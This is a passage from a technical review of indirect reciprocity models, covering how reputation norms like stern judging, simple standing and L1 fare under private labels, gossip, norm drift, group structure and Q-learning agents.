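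A short calculation shows where this leads in a large population. Under stern judging, two observers who make no mistake will disagree about the agent that acted if they already disagreed about its partner, and agree if they agreed about the partner. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen agent. If each of them mislabels with probability e, the chance that exactly one does so is m = 2e(1 − e). After the next act,

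d′ = d(1 − m) + (1 − d)m,

which settles at d = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. With e = 0.01 and full agreement at the start, two observers disagree about a quarter of the population once each agent has acted about 17 times. In the end they agree no more often than two coins would.

Half the population then considers any given agent Good, however that agent behaves. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki credit this result to Uchida and Sasaki's *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013). Agents therefore have no incentive to cooperate, as the payoffs for b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.01 show.

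| Own rule | Everyone else defects | Everyone else discriminates, public labels | Everyone else discriminates, private labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Discriminate | −0.50 | 3.96 | 2.00 |

With public labels, stern judging turned the donation game into a stag hunt. With private labels, the payoff from defecting is 0.50 higher whatever the others do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A larger benefit does not help, because defectors and discriminators receive it equally often.

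Other norms pass on less disagreement. Image scoring passes on none because it ignores the partner's label, and *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes that reputations therefore change the same way whether labels are public or private. Under simple standing, any agent that cooperates is Good, so observers who disagree about the partner disagree about the agent only when it defects. Under shunning, all observers agree that an agent that defects is Bad, but they may disagree about one that cooperates.

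Changing the partner's label changes the verdict on both actions in only four of the sixteen norms. These are stern judging, its opposite, and two norms that judge only by the partner's label. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that the four are indistinguishable under private labels, because under each of them half the population sees any given person as Good.

### The leading eight without a shared record

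Uchida examined the general problem in *Effect of private information on indirect reciprocity* (2010). In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2023), Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin cite it among works in which disagreement makes justified behaviour look unjustified and eventually undermines cooperation.

In the best-known test of the leading eight, *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues found that most of the eight fail to evolve when labels are private, and that those that do evolve cannot sustain full cooperation. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), includes the study and gives the details. In the main runs, each leading-eight strategy competed separately against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors.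 There were 50 agents, who imitated higher earners, with b = 5 and c = 1. Observers saw each encounter with probability 0.9 and misread what they saw with probability 0.05.

Defectors dominated in four of the eight contests, including those with stern judging and simple standing. In a fifth, the leading-eight strategy coexisted with defectors, but nobody cooperated. Two other strategies reached moderate frequencies, and only a third-order norm called consistent standing prevailed over its rivals. Even with these last three strategies, the cooperation rate typically stayed below 70 percent as the researchers varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observing an encounter.

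To examine the labels themselves, the researchers mixed 30 users of one norm with 30 cooperators and 30 defectors and ran two million encounters. Under stern judging, the labels ended up random. Under judging, another of the eight norms, everybody came to look Bad. The other six norms still separated conditional cooperators from defectors, so a failure to recognise defectors cannot explain all the defeats. Cooperators usually had the best reputations, better than those of the agents following the norm, which makes it possible for cooperators to spread among them.

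In a separate analysis, the researchers started with a population that agreed on everyone's reputation, except that one agent considered one other agent Bad, and allowed no further errors. Under four of the norms, this disagreement typically caused no further defections in a large population. Under stern judging and judging, it caused one further defection on average. When errors keep occurring, even a low error rate therefore prevents full cooperation under these two norms.

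The differences among the leading eight under private assessment depend largely on one case that their definition leaves open, which is how to label a Good agent that helps a Bad partner. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, found that cooperative norms are stable under private assessment only if such an agent stays Good. Half of the leading eight meet this condition, including simple standing but not stern judging. Labeling the agent Bad keeps out unconditional cooperators and hardly harms discriminators when labels are public. When labels are private, however, agents can also be labeled Bad for helping partners they consider Good.

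### Which cooperative equilibria survive

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki replaced simulation with a mathematical analysis of who considers whom Good. In their model, every agent discriminates according to its own list, and possible invaders differ from the residents in their norm. An agent whose norm always assigns Bad behaves almost like an unconditional defector, and one whose norm always assigns Good behaves almost like an unconditional cooperator. They tested each of the sixteen norms against the other fifteen.

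Only three norms can be evolutionarily stable: simple standing, shunning and always Bad. Always Bad is stable at every benefit and error rate. Stern judging is never stable, because agents using always Bad or shunning can invade it however large the benefit. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range, and the share of encounters in which its users cooperate is roughly the error rate e, or about 1 percent when e = 0.01.

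Simple standing does far better. When errors are rare, its users cooperate in a share 1 − 2e of encounters, or 98 percent at e = 0.01. Most of its users have a Good reputation with nearly everyone, and most users of always Bad have a Bad one. Simple standing is stable only if b/c lies between two bounds, which are farther apart when there are fewer errors. With 10 percent of labels wrong, it was stable at b/c = 3, but image scoring could invade at 1.1 and always Good at 20.

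This conflicts with the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, in which simple standing lost to defectors. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to method. They tested whether rare invaders earn more in a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues computed the chance that a single invader takes over a small one.

The two studies also differ in what counts as a cooperator. Discriminators under simple standing sometimes refuse a partner whom only they consider Bad, and the others then mark them Bad. For small e, a share 1 − 2e of the population considers a discriminator Good. An agent that helps everybody never refuses anyone, so a share 1 − e considers it Good. Its better reputation brings in an extra be, and its extra donations cost 2ce, so it earns more than a discriminator if b > 2c. At b/c = 5, such cooperators can invade, and defectors can then follow them. In Fujimoto and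 Ohtsuki's model, an agent using always Good still marks a few partners Bad by mistake and refuses them, which removes most of the advantage. Simple standing's survival is therefore less secure than the 98 percent suggests, at least where some agents help without consulting their lists.

| Norm | Stable with public labels | Stable with private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Discriminators, reversed discriminators, defectors | Defectors |
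| Simple standing | Discriminators, defectors | Discriminators within limits on b/c, defectors |
| Shunning | Discriminators, who cooperate half the time or less, and defectors | Discriminators in a narrow range, who rarely cooperate, and defectors |

Under stern judging, private opinions eliminate both cooperative equilibria. Discriminators fail because agents disagree about labels, and reversed discriminators fail for the same reason, since swapping the names of the labels does not reduce disagreement. Defection remains an equilibrium because defectors ignore labels and so do not need to agree on them.

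### Gossip

One remedy for the harm caused by disagreement is to let agents compare opinions. Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled this under stern judging. Each observer first judges an agent by one of its acts, and different observers may see different acts. The agents then gossip for T rounds. In each round, each of the N agents picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent under discussion.

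In each round of gossip, two agents pick the same peer with probability 1/N, and then they agree. Each round removes about 1/N of the remaining disagreements, so after T rounds the share left is about e^(−τ), where τ = T/N (e here is the mathematical constant, not the error rate). On average, gossip does not change the number of agents who consider somebody Good. It makes more agents share the same mistakes without correcting them.

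Alternatively, each agent can consult one common source with probability Q. Two agents both do so with probability Q², so a share 1 − Q² of the disagreements remains. This is equivalent to peer gossip when τ = −ln(1 − Q²). In a population of 100, one round of peer gossip has the same effect as a 10 percent chance of consulting the source, and 100 rounds have the same effect as a chance of about 80 percent.

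Discriminators can resist invasion only if b/c exceeds the minimum for public labels and gossip lasts longer than

τ* = ln[ (2 − B / (B − 1/(2(1 − u)))) · B / (B − B*) ].

Here B is b/c, B* is its minimum for public labels, and u is the probability of a wrong label. With B = 5 and error rates of 2 percent for both actions and labels, B* is 1.06 and τ* is about 0.12. The equations of Kawakatsu and colleagues give the values below. The third column shows how well regarded discriminators are when everybody discriminates.

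| Gossip τ | Disagreements left after gossip | Discriminators' average share of Good opinions | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | None |
| 0.12 | 89% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 70% | 49% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 96% | 21% |

Removing about a ninth of the disagreements restores the cooperative equilibrium, but at that point a few defectors can still push the population out of it. At τ = 0.4, cooperation is stable, but it spreads only once nearly half the population discriminates, compared with about a fifth when labels are public. More gossip therefore makes cooperation easier to reach as well as more frequent. These results assume that agents pass on their opinions honestly. Kawakatsu and colleagues also studied biased gossip, in which agents share false opinions, and found that it can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size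 of the bias.

Generosity does not solve the problem. In repeated games between the same two players, occasionally forgiving a defection helps them recover from errors. Schmid, Shati and colleagues tried similar random leniency with the leading eight, but cooperation still did not evolve. Replacing the two labels with a numerical score worked better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), observers keep a running score for each agent and consider the agent Good if the score passes a threshold, so one misread act often doesn't change the agent's label.

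### Updating the recipient's label

Observers can also come to agree without exchanging opinions, by watching how others treat an agent. *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (Tham and colleagues, 2026) lets observers update the recipient's label as well as the acting agent's. According to Kobe University, where Tham works, the most effective rule for updating the recipient's label was "recipient image scoring", under which an agent becomes Good when it receives help and Bad when somebody refuses to help it.

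In the earlier example, Carl wrongly considers Ben Bad and then sees Dora help Ben. Under recipient image scoring, Carl now marks Ben Good, and the original disagreement is over. All observers of an encounter give its recipient the same new label, apart from fresh mistakes, whatever they thought before. Suppose this rule is added to stern judging in the calculation of d, with agents acting and receiving equally often and the same error rate for both labels. Half of all labels then come from the recipient rule, and disagreement settles at

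d = 2m / (1 + 2m),

or about 4 percent for e = 0.01, instead of 50 percent.

Agreement alone does not guarantee cooperation, so Tham and colleagues also searched more than a million combinations of rules on the supercomputer Fugaku. They found 61 norms that were evolutionarily stable and produced high cooperation, and all 61 updated the recipient's label in some way. Simple standing, which updates only the acting agent's label, is stable against the narrower set of rivals that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki considered, so a norm's stability depends partly on which alternatives are included.

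Under this rule, if Carl refuses Ben by mistake, everyone watching marks Ben Bad, even though Ben has done nothing. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says future research is needed to find out whether people actually judge recipients this way.

### A partner that everybody meets

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) adds an artificial agent with a fixed action rule to a population of 100 adaptive agents, which stand in for humans. The "punishment dilemma" is the problem from the third step of the example, where Carl punishes an agent he considers Bad and the others punish Carl for it. Error rates are 1 percent, and some share of each agent's encounters is with the artificial agent. The artificial agent may have many copies, but they all hold the same opinions.

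Without the artificial agent, cooperation stayed close to zero under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, even when b was much larger than c. It was higher under image scoring but remained below 65 percent. The researchers then introduced an artificial agent that discriminates. In the main version, people judge the agent by its actions alone, as in image scoring, and judge one another by the norm under study. Under simple standing, a small share of encounters with the agent greatly increased cooperation. Cooperation also rose under image scoring. Under stern judging and shunning, it changed little until the share of encounters passed a threshold, and then became almost universal.

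The artificial agent deals directly with a large part of the population, so it can tell defectors from cooperators more easily than the other agents can. It helps the cooperators, which raises their payoff above that of defectors. It can also give observers a partner whose reputation they agree on. Once most of the population cooperates, the artificial agent cooperates too and most observers consider it Good, so under stern judging they also agree about anyone who helps it or refuses to help it.

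The adaptive agents mostly became unconditional cooperators, with some discriminators among them, and in effect relied on the artificial agent to discriminate. Cooperation therefore depended a good deal on the artificial agent's rule. An artificial agent that helped everybody reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that helped nobody reduced it in most cases.

Cooperation and agreement did not always rise together. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where agents who had agreed that nearly everybody was Bad began to consider some Good. In another version, the other agents judged the artificial agent by the same norm as everyone else. Under stern judging, cooperation still jumped once b/c was high enough, and at a lower ratio than before, but disagreement stayed at its maximum, with the other agents agreeing about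 one another no more often than chance. The artificial agent's help for cooperators was enough to make cooperation advantageous.

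## Agents that choose their own norms, 2006 to 2026: drift and competition

Agents can learn norms as well as action rules. In the simulations of *Stern-Judging*, a tribe that lost a conflict shifted its norm towards the winner's. Agents in a tribe could change how they acted but not how they judged. Chalub, Santos and Pacheco studied a similar competition between groups in *The evolution of norms* (2006). In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin object that such models offer little insight into what happens when individuals change their norms one at a time.

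Conflict between tribes favours a norm that raises a tribe's average payoff. Imitation depends on comparing the payoffs of two individuals, so it cannot favour a norm that benefits everyone in a tribe equally, including members who judge differently.

### One norm for each agent

In the bottom-up model of Xu and colleagues, each agent has one of the 64 combinations of an action rule and a norm, and an imitator copies both together. The model has 50 agents and b/c = 5, and agents that mean to cooperate fail 8 percent of the time. Each encounter updates only one agent's label. Judges misread the other party's label 1 percent of the time, and the new label comes out wrong another 1 percent of the time. For comparison, the researchers ran the same model with stern judging imposed on every agent, as Santos and colleagues had done.

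Cooperation almost disappeared when agents chose their own norms. In the smallest populations, agents cooperated 7 percent as often as they did under imposed stern judging, and in populations of more than 50, about 3 percent as often. Imposed stern judging produces cooperation in roughly five of every six encounters, so 3 percent of that rate is about one encounter in forty. Larger populations cooperated less, whereas under an imposed norm they cooperate more. Greatly raising the benefit of cooperation relative to what the cooperator gives up did not close the gap.

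Unconditional defectors held more than 80 percent of the long-run distribution. They account for 16 of the 64 strategies, so they would hold 25 percent if all strategies were equally common. No norm was strongly favoured over the others. Defectors ignore labels, so in a population of defectors it makes no difference which norm each agent uses to judge others.

### How a worse norm gets in

Discriminators can repel a direct invasion by defectors under four norms: shunning, stern judging, image scoring and simple standing. Reversed discriminators can do the same under the mirror images of these norms. But defectors can still invade any of these eight populations in two steps.

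1. Everybody discriminates and uses stern judging. If one agent starts to defect, it soon gets a Bad label and earns much less than the others. With the payoffs of the imposed-norm model, the chance that defection spreads from this one agent to all 50 is below one in a billion billion.
2. One agent keeps discriminating but starts to mark every partner Good, whatever the partner did. It earns about the same as everyone else, so its strategy takes over the population with a probability of about 1/50.
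3. Everybody still discriminates and almost everybody is Good, but defecting no longer harms anyone's reputation. A new defector receives as many donations as the others and makes none. Its strategy takes over with a probability of about 60 percent.

The second step is possible because all agents act on the same public labels. An agent's norm determines its partners' labels, while other agents' norms determine its own label. Two discriminators with different norms therefore treat partners the same way and receive the same treatment. Imitation favors neither, so their relative numbers change by neutral drift.

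A good norm can spread by chance as easily as a bad one, but more of the possible replacements for stern judging are bad. Unlike stern judging, 12 of the 15 norms that could replace it among discriminators do not keep defectors out. If new strategies are drawn with equal probability from the other 63, and each of these 12 spreads at the neutral rate, a population loses its protection against defectors by this route after about 260 experiments on average.

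A variation on the earlier tipping-point calculation shows how protection fades as a bad norm spreads. Suppose a share s of the judges use one of the four protective norms, and the rest give the same label to agents that help Good partners and agents that refuse them. Discriminators then gain an advantage in reputation only from the share s. They earn more than defectors if

b · x · s · (1 − 2e) > c,

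where x is the share of discriminators and e the rate of wrong labels. With b/c = 5 and e = 0.01, the product of x and s must be above about 0.20. If only half of the judges use a protective norm, the tipping point rises from a fifth of the population to 41 percent. If fewer than a fifth do, defectors can invade even when everyone else discriminates. A population of discriminators can therefore lose almost four fifths of its competent judges before defection starts to pay, and until then no individual earns less for judging badly.

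Stability tests that vary only the action rule, such as those in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, cannot detect this weakness. The weakness is also specific to norms for judging others. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses norms for acting on shared signals, such as stopping at a red light. These norms directly affect their followers' payoffs, so imitation can select among them.

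Xu and colleagues doubt that cooperation would recover if agents experimented more often or labels settled more slowly, but they infer this from models with an imposed norm. The payoff argument supports their view, because an agent's norm barely affects its own payoff however often agents experiment.

### Restricting the choice of norms

Xu and colleagues also let agents choose from smaller sets of norms. They tested all 680 sets of two or three norms and listed those with a cooperation index of at least 0.2, counting sets that differ only by a swap of labels as one.

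| Norms that agents can choose | Cooperation index | Percentage of the best imposed norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging, simple standing | 0.71 | 85 |
| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning | 0.38 | 46 |
| Stern judging, simple standing, image scoring | 0.30 | 36 |
| Stern judging, image scoring | 0.30 | 36 |
| Stern judging, mirror of shunning | 0.29 | 34 |
| Simple standing, shunning | 0.27 | 33 |
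| Stern judging, shunning, mirror of shunning | 0.25 | 30 |
| Stern judging, shunning, image scoring | 0.23 | 27 |
| Stern judging, simple standing, mirror of shunning | 0.20 | 23 |

Cooperation falls little when agents can choose only between stern judging and simple standing. Drift still moves the population from one norm to the other, but both norms keep defectors out and give discriminators a Good label for refusing a Bad partner. Adding any third norm cuts cooperation by nearly half or more.

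Similarity between norms, which Xu and colleagues use to explain the ranking, accounts for only part of it. The norms in the successful sets differ from one another in only one or two of their four bits. But stern judging differs by one bit from both simple standing and shunning, yet its pair with simple standing reaches 85 percent and its pair with shunning 34 percent. (The table lists the pair with shunning with its labels swapped.) Under shunning, discriminators mostly refuse to cooperate with one another, so cooperation falls whenever drift brings the population to that norm, even if no defector appears.

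The meaning of the labels matters too. When agents can already choose stern judging or simple standing, adding shunning leaves 46 percent of the best imposed level, while adding the mirror of shunning leaves 23 percent. Shunning and its mirror are equally strict, and stern judging works with either meaning of the labels. But simple standing sustains cooperation only when 1 means Good, while the mirror of shunning does so only when 0 means Good.

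### Judging as a public good

Xu and colleagues describe a reputation system as a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they help maintain it, and compare false reports to pollution. Agents in their model give up nothing to judge others, but this doesn't give them a reason to judge well, because they also lose nothing by judging badly.

A judge's norm can harm other agents far more than it affects the judge's own payoff. Suppose 50 discriminators use stern judging, with b = 5, c = 1 and very few errors. In each round, every agent makes one decision and gets one new label. One agent then starts to label every partner Bad. About one agent per round gets an undeserved Bad label and misses a donation, so the others together lose about 5 in benefits and save about 1 in costs. The bad judge loses nothing and ends up about 0.1 ahead of the average agent, because it judges everybody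 except itself. In a small population, harsh norms may therefore spread slightly faster than they would by drift alone.

Judging takes effort in practice, so agents may be tempted to leave it to others. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) proposes giving agents who don't pay for the assessment system a bad image before any encounter. Discriminators then refuse to help them, and this stabilised cooperation under a broad range of conditions. Failure to pay is easy to define, but applying the remedy to the agents of Xu and colleagues would require a norm for judging judges, to decide which judgements are bad.

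Radzvilavicius and colleagues gave agents a different choice: rely on their own opinions or trust the labels of a public institution. Trust in the institution could spread by imitation, depending on the institution's size and tolerance. Here the choice affects the agent's own payoff, because it determines which partners the agent helps. Agents who trust the institution also agree with one another, so they are less likely to help someone who will later refuse to help them.

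Xu and colleagues conclude that reputation alone is not enough when agents are free to choose their norms. They suggest adding repeated encounters between the same partners, policing of reports, or some structure in the population. Later studies have concentrated on population structure.

### Groups that share their opinions

Kessinger and colleagues divide a large population into "gossip groups", each with its own norm. Members of a group hold the same opinion of every agent in the population. Every agent discriminates and meets every other agent, inside and outside its group. From time to time, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and may join that agent's group, adopting its norm and all its current opinions.

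With two groups, the result is usually bistable. A group grows if its share of the population is above some threshold and disappears if it is below. Write g₁₂ for the share of group 1 that group 2 considers Good, and g₁₁ for the share of group 1 that group 1 itself considers Good. When the groups are equally large, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

The first term compares cooperation within the two groups, where each donation adds b − c to the group's total. The second compares the donations each group makes to the other. When a member of group 2 helps a member of group 1, group 2 loses c and group 1 gains b, so the difference between the groups changes by b + c. A group therefore does well if its members help one another and receive more help from outsiders than they give them.

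If both groups use the same norm, both terms are zero and the threshold is one half. The larger group then grows, because its members share their opinions with more of the agents they meet. Different norms can shift the threshold. Kessinger and colleagues call a norm stronger than its rival if a group using it can start below one half and still take over. The table shows the opinions they calculated for stern judging against three rivals, with 2 percent errors in acting and in judging. It also shows the value of the left-hand side for c = 1.

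| Rival norm | Stern judges' view of themselves | Rivals' view of themselves | Stern judges' view of rivals | Rivals' view of stern judges | Value at b = 5 | Value at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Image scoring | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 1.70 | 0.62 |
| Shunning | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 1.74 | About 0 |

When stern judging competes with simple standing, the two groups cooperate equally well internally. Stern judging has the advantage because its users think less of the other group than that group thinks of them, so they give less than they receive. Against shunning, stern judges give more than they receive but cooperate far more among themselves. At b = 2 these two effects roughly cancel, the only case in which Kessinger and colleagues found that stern judging was not the stronger norm. Even then, unconditional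 defectors could invade at some stage as the group of shunners grew.

Groups using stern judging or simple standing can replace image scoring from any starting share. At b = 10, they can also replace shunning when up to 80 percent of the population uses it. Among the leading eight, stern judging was stronger than every rival except one very similar third-order norm, which beat it only when the benefit was low.

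Selection protects an established norm here, whereas nothing protected one under the assumptions of Xu and colleagues. An agent that joins a very small group disagrees with almost everybody it meets, so it often helps partners who will not help it. The same disadvantage also prevents improvement, so a population that uses shunning will not move to stern judging if only a handful of agents try it.

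Two earlier studies co-written by Uchida (2010 and 2018) had found that different norms could coexist in the long run. Kessinger and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier models' omission of errors in judging. Without these errors, a population of discriminators comes to consider everybody Good, and everybody helps everybody. The norms differ only when an agent meets a Bad partner, which never happens in such a population, so no norm has an advantage. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses a similar two-group model in which the cost of cooperating varies with the environment. It also finds that competition between norms is typically bistable when the environment stays constant.

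In another version of the model of Kessinger and colleagues, agents meet outsiders less often than members of their own group. An encounter with an outsider takes place only with probability ω, so the second term of the condition is multiplied by ω. This helps stern judging. At b = 2 and ω = 0.5, its advantage over shunning rises from about 0 to about 0.43 if the opinions in the table stay the same. Agents also gain by avoiding outsiders, and a newcomer that avoids them more than the residents do can always invade unless dealings with outsiders are more rewarding. Groups therefore tend to become more closed over time.

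Competition ends with one group, but a population that stays divided has trouble cooperating even if all groups use the same norm. Under stern judging, the average share of agents considered Good is 93 percent with one group and 71 percent with two. At b = 2, this share must stay above about 67 percent to keep defectors out, which leaves little margin for a third group. Under simple standing, cooperation survives with any number of groups.

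### Private opinions and larger sets of norms

When labels are private, an agent's norm affects its payoff, because an agent that judges differently also helps different partners. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* tested whether this effect is enough to protect cooperative norms. It compared 258 strategies, most of them discriminators with a third-order norm. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies and 38 defecting ones could resist every rival, whatever the initial opinions, but with errors only unconditional defection could. Errors reduced cooperation among agents that shared a strategy, and these agents sometimes helped newcomers more than they helped one another.

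The test counted a strategy as safe even if a newcomer earned exactly as much as the residents. Neutral drift therefore caused none of these failures, and it might still displace even the 15 strategies that passed without errors. The test also covered only rare newcomers in a very large population. To work out how much time a population spends at each strategy, one needs the probability of moving from each strategy to every other.

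Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, computed these chances on the Fugaku supercomputer, with more than 500 million simulations of a million encounters each. Populations had 50 agents with private opinions, and in the main runs all agents saw every encounter. There are 36 distinct strategies with second-order norms and 2,080 with third-order norms.

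In a single mixed population, cooperation was close to zero with the second-order strategies and stayed below 20 percent with the third-order ones. Some leading-eight strategies did well when they competed only with unconditional cooperators and defectors. Three of these (L1, consistent standing and staying), all of which use third-order norms, could also replace defectors. But these populations did not last when all 2,080 strategies were available.

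Drift again let defectors spread, although it affected actions and not norms. Unconditional cooperators can spread by nearly neutral drift, as they can under an imposed norm of simple standing, and defectors then replace them. The cooperators sometimes spread directly and sometimes only after one leading-eight strategy has replaced another.

Stability does not guarantee that a norm will spread. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had found that simple standing could resist rare invaders under private opinions, but Murase and Hilbe found that it rarely replaces defectors. Defectors earn Good labels by refusing to help one another, and agents using simple standing then help them. The main difference under L1 is that a Bad agent stays Bad when it refuses to help another Bad agent, so defectors earn almost nothing.

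Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. Agents met only members of their own group and mostly copied them. They rarely copied someone from another group or tried a random strategy, so most groups used a single strategy at any given time. With second-order norms, cooperation usually remained below half. With third-order norms, almost all agents cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates.

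L1 was usually the most successful strategy. Its norm assigns Good for every act of cooperation and Bad for every defection, except when a Good agent defects against a Bad one. In a typical run, defecting groups dominated at first, and then more and more groups switched to L1 or a close variant. A few defecting groups remained, and according to Murase and Hilbe, they kept unconditional cooperators from taking over everywhere. Cooperation therefore required enough groups.

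This arrangement resembles the tribes of 2006, but no group conquers another and every change starts with an individual. Good judging still benefits everyone in a group equally but no longer benefits outsiders, so groups with a good norm earn more, and agents elsewhere copy their members.

### Which assumptions produce the different results

| Model | Opinions that agents act on | Norms available | Outcome |
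|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One public label | All 16 simple norms | Mostly defection |
| Kessinger and colleagues | Their group's | Two at a time | Usually stern judging |
| Kessinger and colleagues, private version | Their own | Two at a time | Simple standing does best |
| Murase and Hilbe, one population | Their own | All third-order norms | Cooperation below 20 percent |
| Murase and Hilbe, many groups | Their own | All third-order norms | Almost full cooperation, often with L1 |

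Whether selection can act on norms depends on whose opinions an agent uses. Xu and colleagues pool everyone's judgements into one label, so agents with different norms earn the same payoff. In the other models, an agent that changes its norm or its group also changes which partners it helps.

Which norm does best depends on how closely opinions agree. Kessinger and colleagues tested this in their own model by giving each agent private opinions, so that an agent joining a group still adopted its norm but no longer its opinions. Stern judging then did badly, and simple standing did better than the other three norms over a range of benefits. Murase and Hilbe explain the difference between their results and those of Kessinger and colleagues in the same way. Stern judging needs almost perfectly shared opinions, while L1 limits the spread of disagreement because observers who agree that an agent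 is Good still agree after the agent helps someone, whatever they think of the recipient.

A wider range of strategies can help or hinder cooperation. In Kessinger and colleagues' main analysis of competing norms, everyone discriminates, so the analysis cannot show a population moving to defection through unconditional cooperation. Murase and Hilbe allow that route, and in a single population it undoes most of the cooperation that third-order norms make possible. In divided populations, however, the third-order norms help because they include L1, which the second-order set lacks.

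Group structure also has different effects in the two studies. In Kessinger and colleagues' model, members of a group share opinions but interact with everybody. In Murase and Hilbe's model, members interact only with one another and don't share opinions, and the group boundaries affect how strategies spread. Murase and Hilbe's two sets of runs use the same strategies and private opinions, so dividing the agents into groups is what raises cooperation from under 20 percent to almost full.

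Murase and Hilbe suggest testing which norm people use by asking how they judge a Good person who helps a Bad one. That person stays Good under L1 but becomes Bad under stern judging. They cite one recent experiment in which people usually judged such helpers as good, but similar experiments with infants seem to suggest the opposite.

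## Learning to use labels under an imposed norm, 2021 to 2026

An imposed norm keeps judges from drifting, which leaves the simpler question of whether agents learn to act on the labels. Imitators usually do under stern judging. In the first half of their 2021 study, Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether Q-learners, which learn only from their own rewards, also do.

### Ten Q-learners under stern judging

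In the main experiment, 10 agents met in random pairs and chose their actions at the same time. A central judge then labelled both agents in the pair by stern judging. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, so each agent took part in about 40 per episode. Agents stored their encounters, updated their estimates from them and then discarded them, because the other agents' behaviour may since have changed. The learning rate was 0.01 and the exploration rate 10 percent throughout. The researchers kept c at 1, varied b and averaged 20 runs for each setting. They measured cooperation by the agents' rewards in the second half of each run.

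At b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40 percent. At b/c = 5, the agents did about as badly under stern judging as under always Bad, where labels carry no information. For 10 imitators at the same ratio, the paper quotes a prediction of up to 75 percent cooperation in one passage and up to 70 percent in another. The Q-learners mostly ended up as unconditional defectors.

### Why the learners settled on defection

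Universal defection is still an equilibrium under stern judging, and Anastassacos and colleagues give two reasons why Q-learners tend towards it. Each learner treats the others' current behaviour as permanent, and while the others defect, defecting is the best reply. Early behaviour is also erratic, so an agent's first encounters reveal little about how partners will eventually respond to its label. If partners act at random, for example, they help Good and Bad agents equally often, so a Good label brings no benefit. Cooperating still lowers an agent's payoff by 1 per encounter, so agents learn to defect before discriminating can become worthwhile.

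Geng and colleagues worked out when Q-learners that follow one of the leading eight norms will keep following it. If agents always know their partner's label and rarely explore, the condition is that the discount factor γ exceeds c/b. At b/c = 5, γ must be above 0.2. The learners of 2021 had a γ of 0.99, so impatience was not the obstacle.

Geng and colleagues assume that a learner sees its own label as well as its partner's. Anastassacos and colleagues define action rules that use both labels, but describe the learner's situation as the partner's label alone. This may matter more than any of the numerical settings, although they do not discuss it. In Q-learning, future rewards affect the estimate for an action only through the next situation. The action changes only the agent's own label, so a situation without that label leaves out the action's effect.

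Suppose all other agents discriminate and nearly everyone is Good, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The table shows the long-run value of each action when a learner meets a Good partner. The first two rows use the formulas of Geng and colleagues, and the third repeats the calculation without the learner's own label.

| What the learner observes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels, its own being Good | 400 | 396.05 |
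| Both labels, its own being Bad | 395 | 391.05 |
| Only the partner's label | 400 | 401 |

In the first two rows, a learner that defects saves 1 now but faces its next partner with a Bad label and loses a donation of 5. Cooperating is therefore better by γb − c, or 3.95. In the third row, the next situation is "a Good partner", which has the same value whatever the learner has just done, so defecting is better by c. The learner still loses the donation one encounter later, but that loss lowers the estimate for whichever action it takes then.

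On this calculation, a learner that sees only its partner's label and has accurate estimates will rank defection first, however many partners discriminate. It can still end up cooperating if its estimates are out of date. If it defects for several episodes among discriminators, its label is mostly Bad, it receives little, and its estimate for defecting falls. Its estimate for cooperating hardly changes because it seldom cooperates, so at some point cooperating looks better and the learner switches. Its label then turns Good and its income rises, which seems to confirm the choice. This kind of cooperation is fragile and depends on having enough partners who respond to labels.

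### Seeding the population with discriminators

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies, both at b/c = 5. In one, seeding, they replaced some of the 10 agents with fixed discriminators and let the others learn for 50,000 episodes. Under stern judging, cooperation jumped when 20 percent of the agents were seeds, and the population reached it reliably at that share and above. Seeds did not help in the same way under always Bad. Discriminators rarely meet anyone with a Good label under that norm, so they nearly always defect.

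Seeding also determined what the labels meant. The learners adopted the seeds' rule, and reversed discriminators were absent in the long run because seeds refuse to help anyone marked 0. Unconditional cooperation did not last either, because agents that help Bad partners lose the seeds' help.

The figure of 20 percent is close to the tipping point calculated earlier for an imposed norm. For a learner surrounded by defectors and seeds, discriminating pays once seeds make up more than

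c / (bγ(1 − 2e))

of its partners, where e is the rate of wrong labels. With the settings of the experiment, this is 20.2 percent. In a population of 10, a learner has nine possible partners, so one seed makes up 11 percent of them and two seeds make up 22 percent. Two seeds are therefore just enough to make universal defection among the learners stop being an equilibrium, which would explain why the change was so abrupt.

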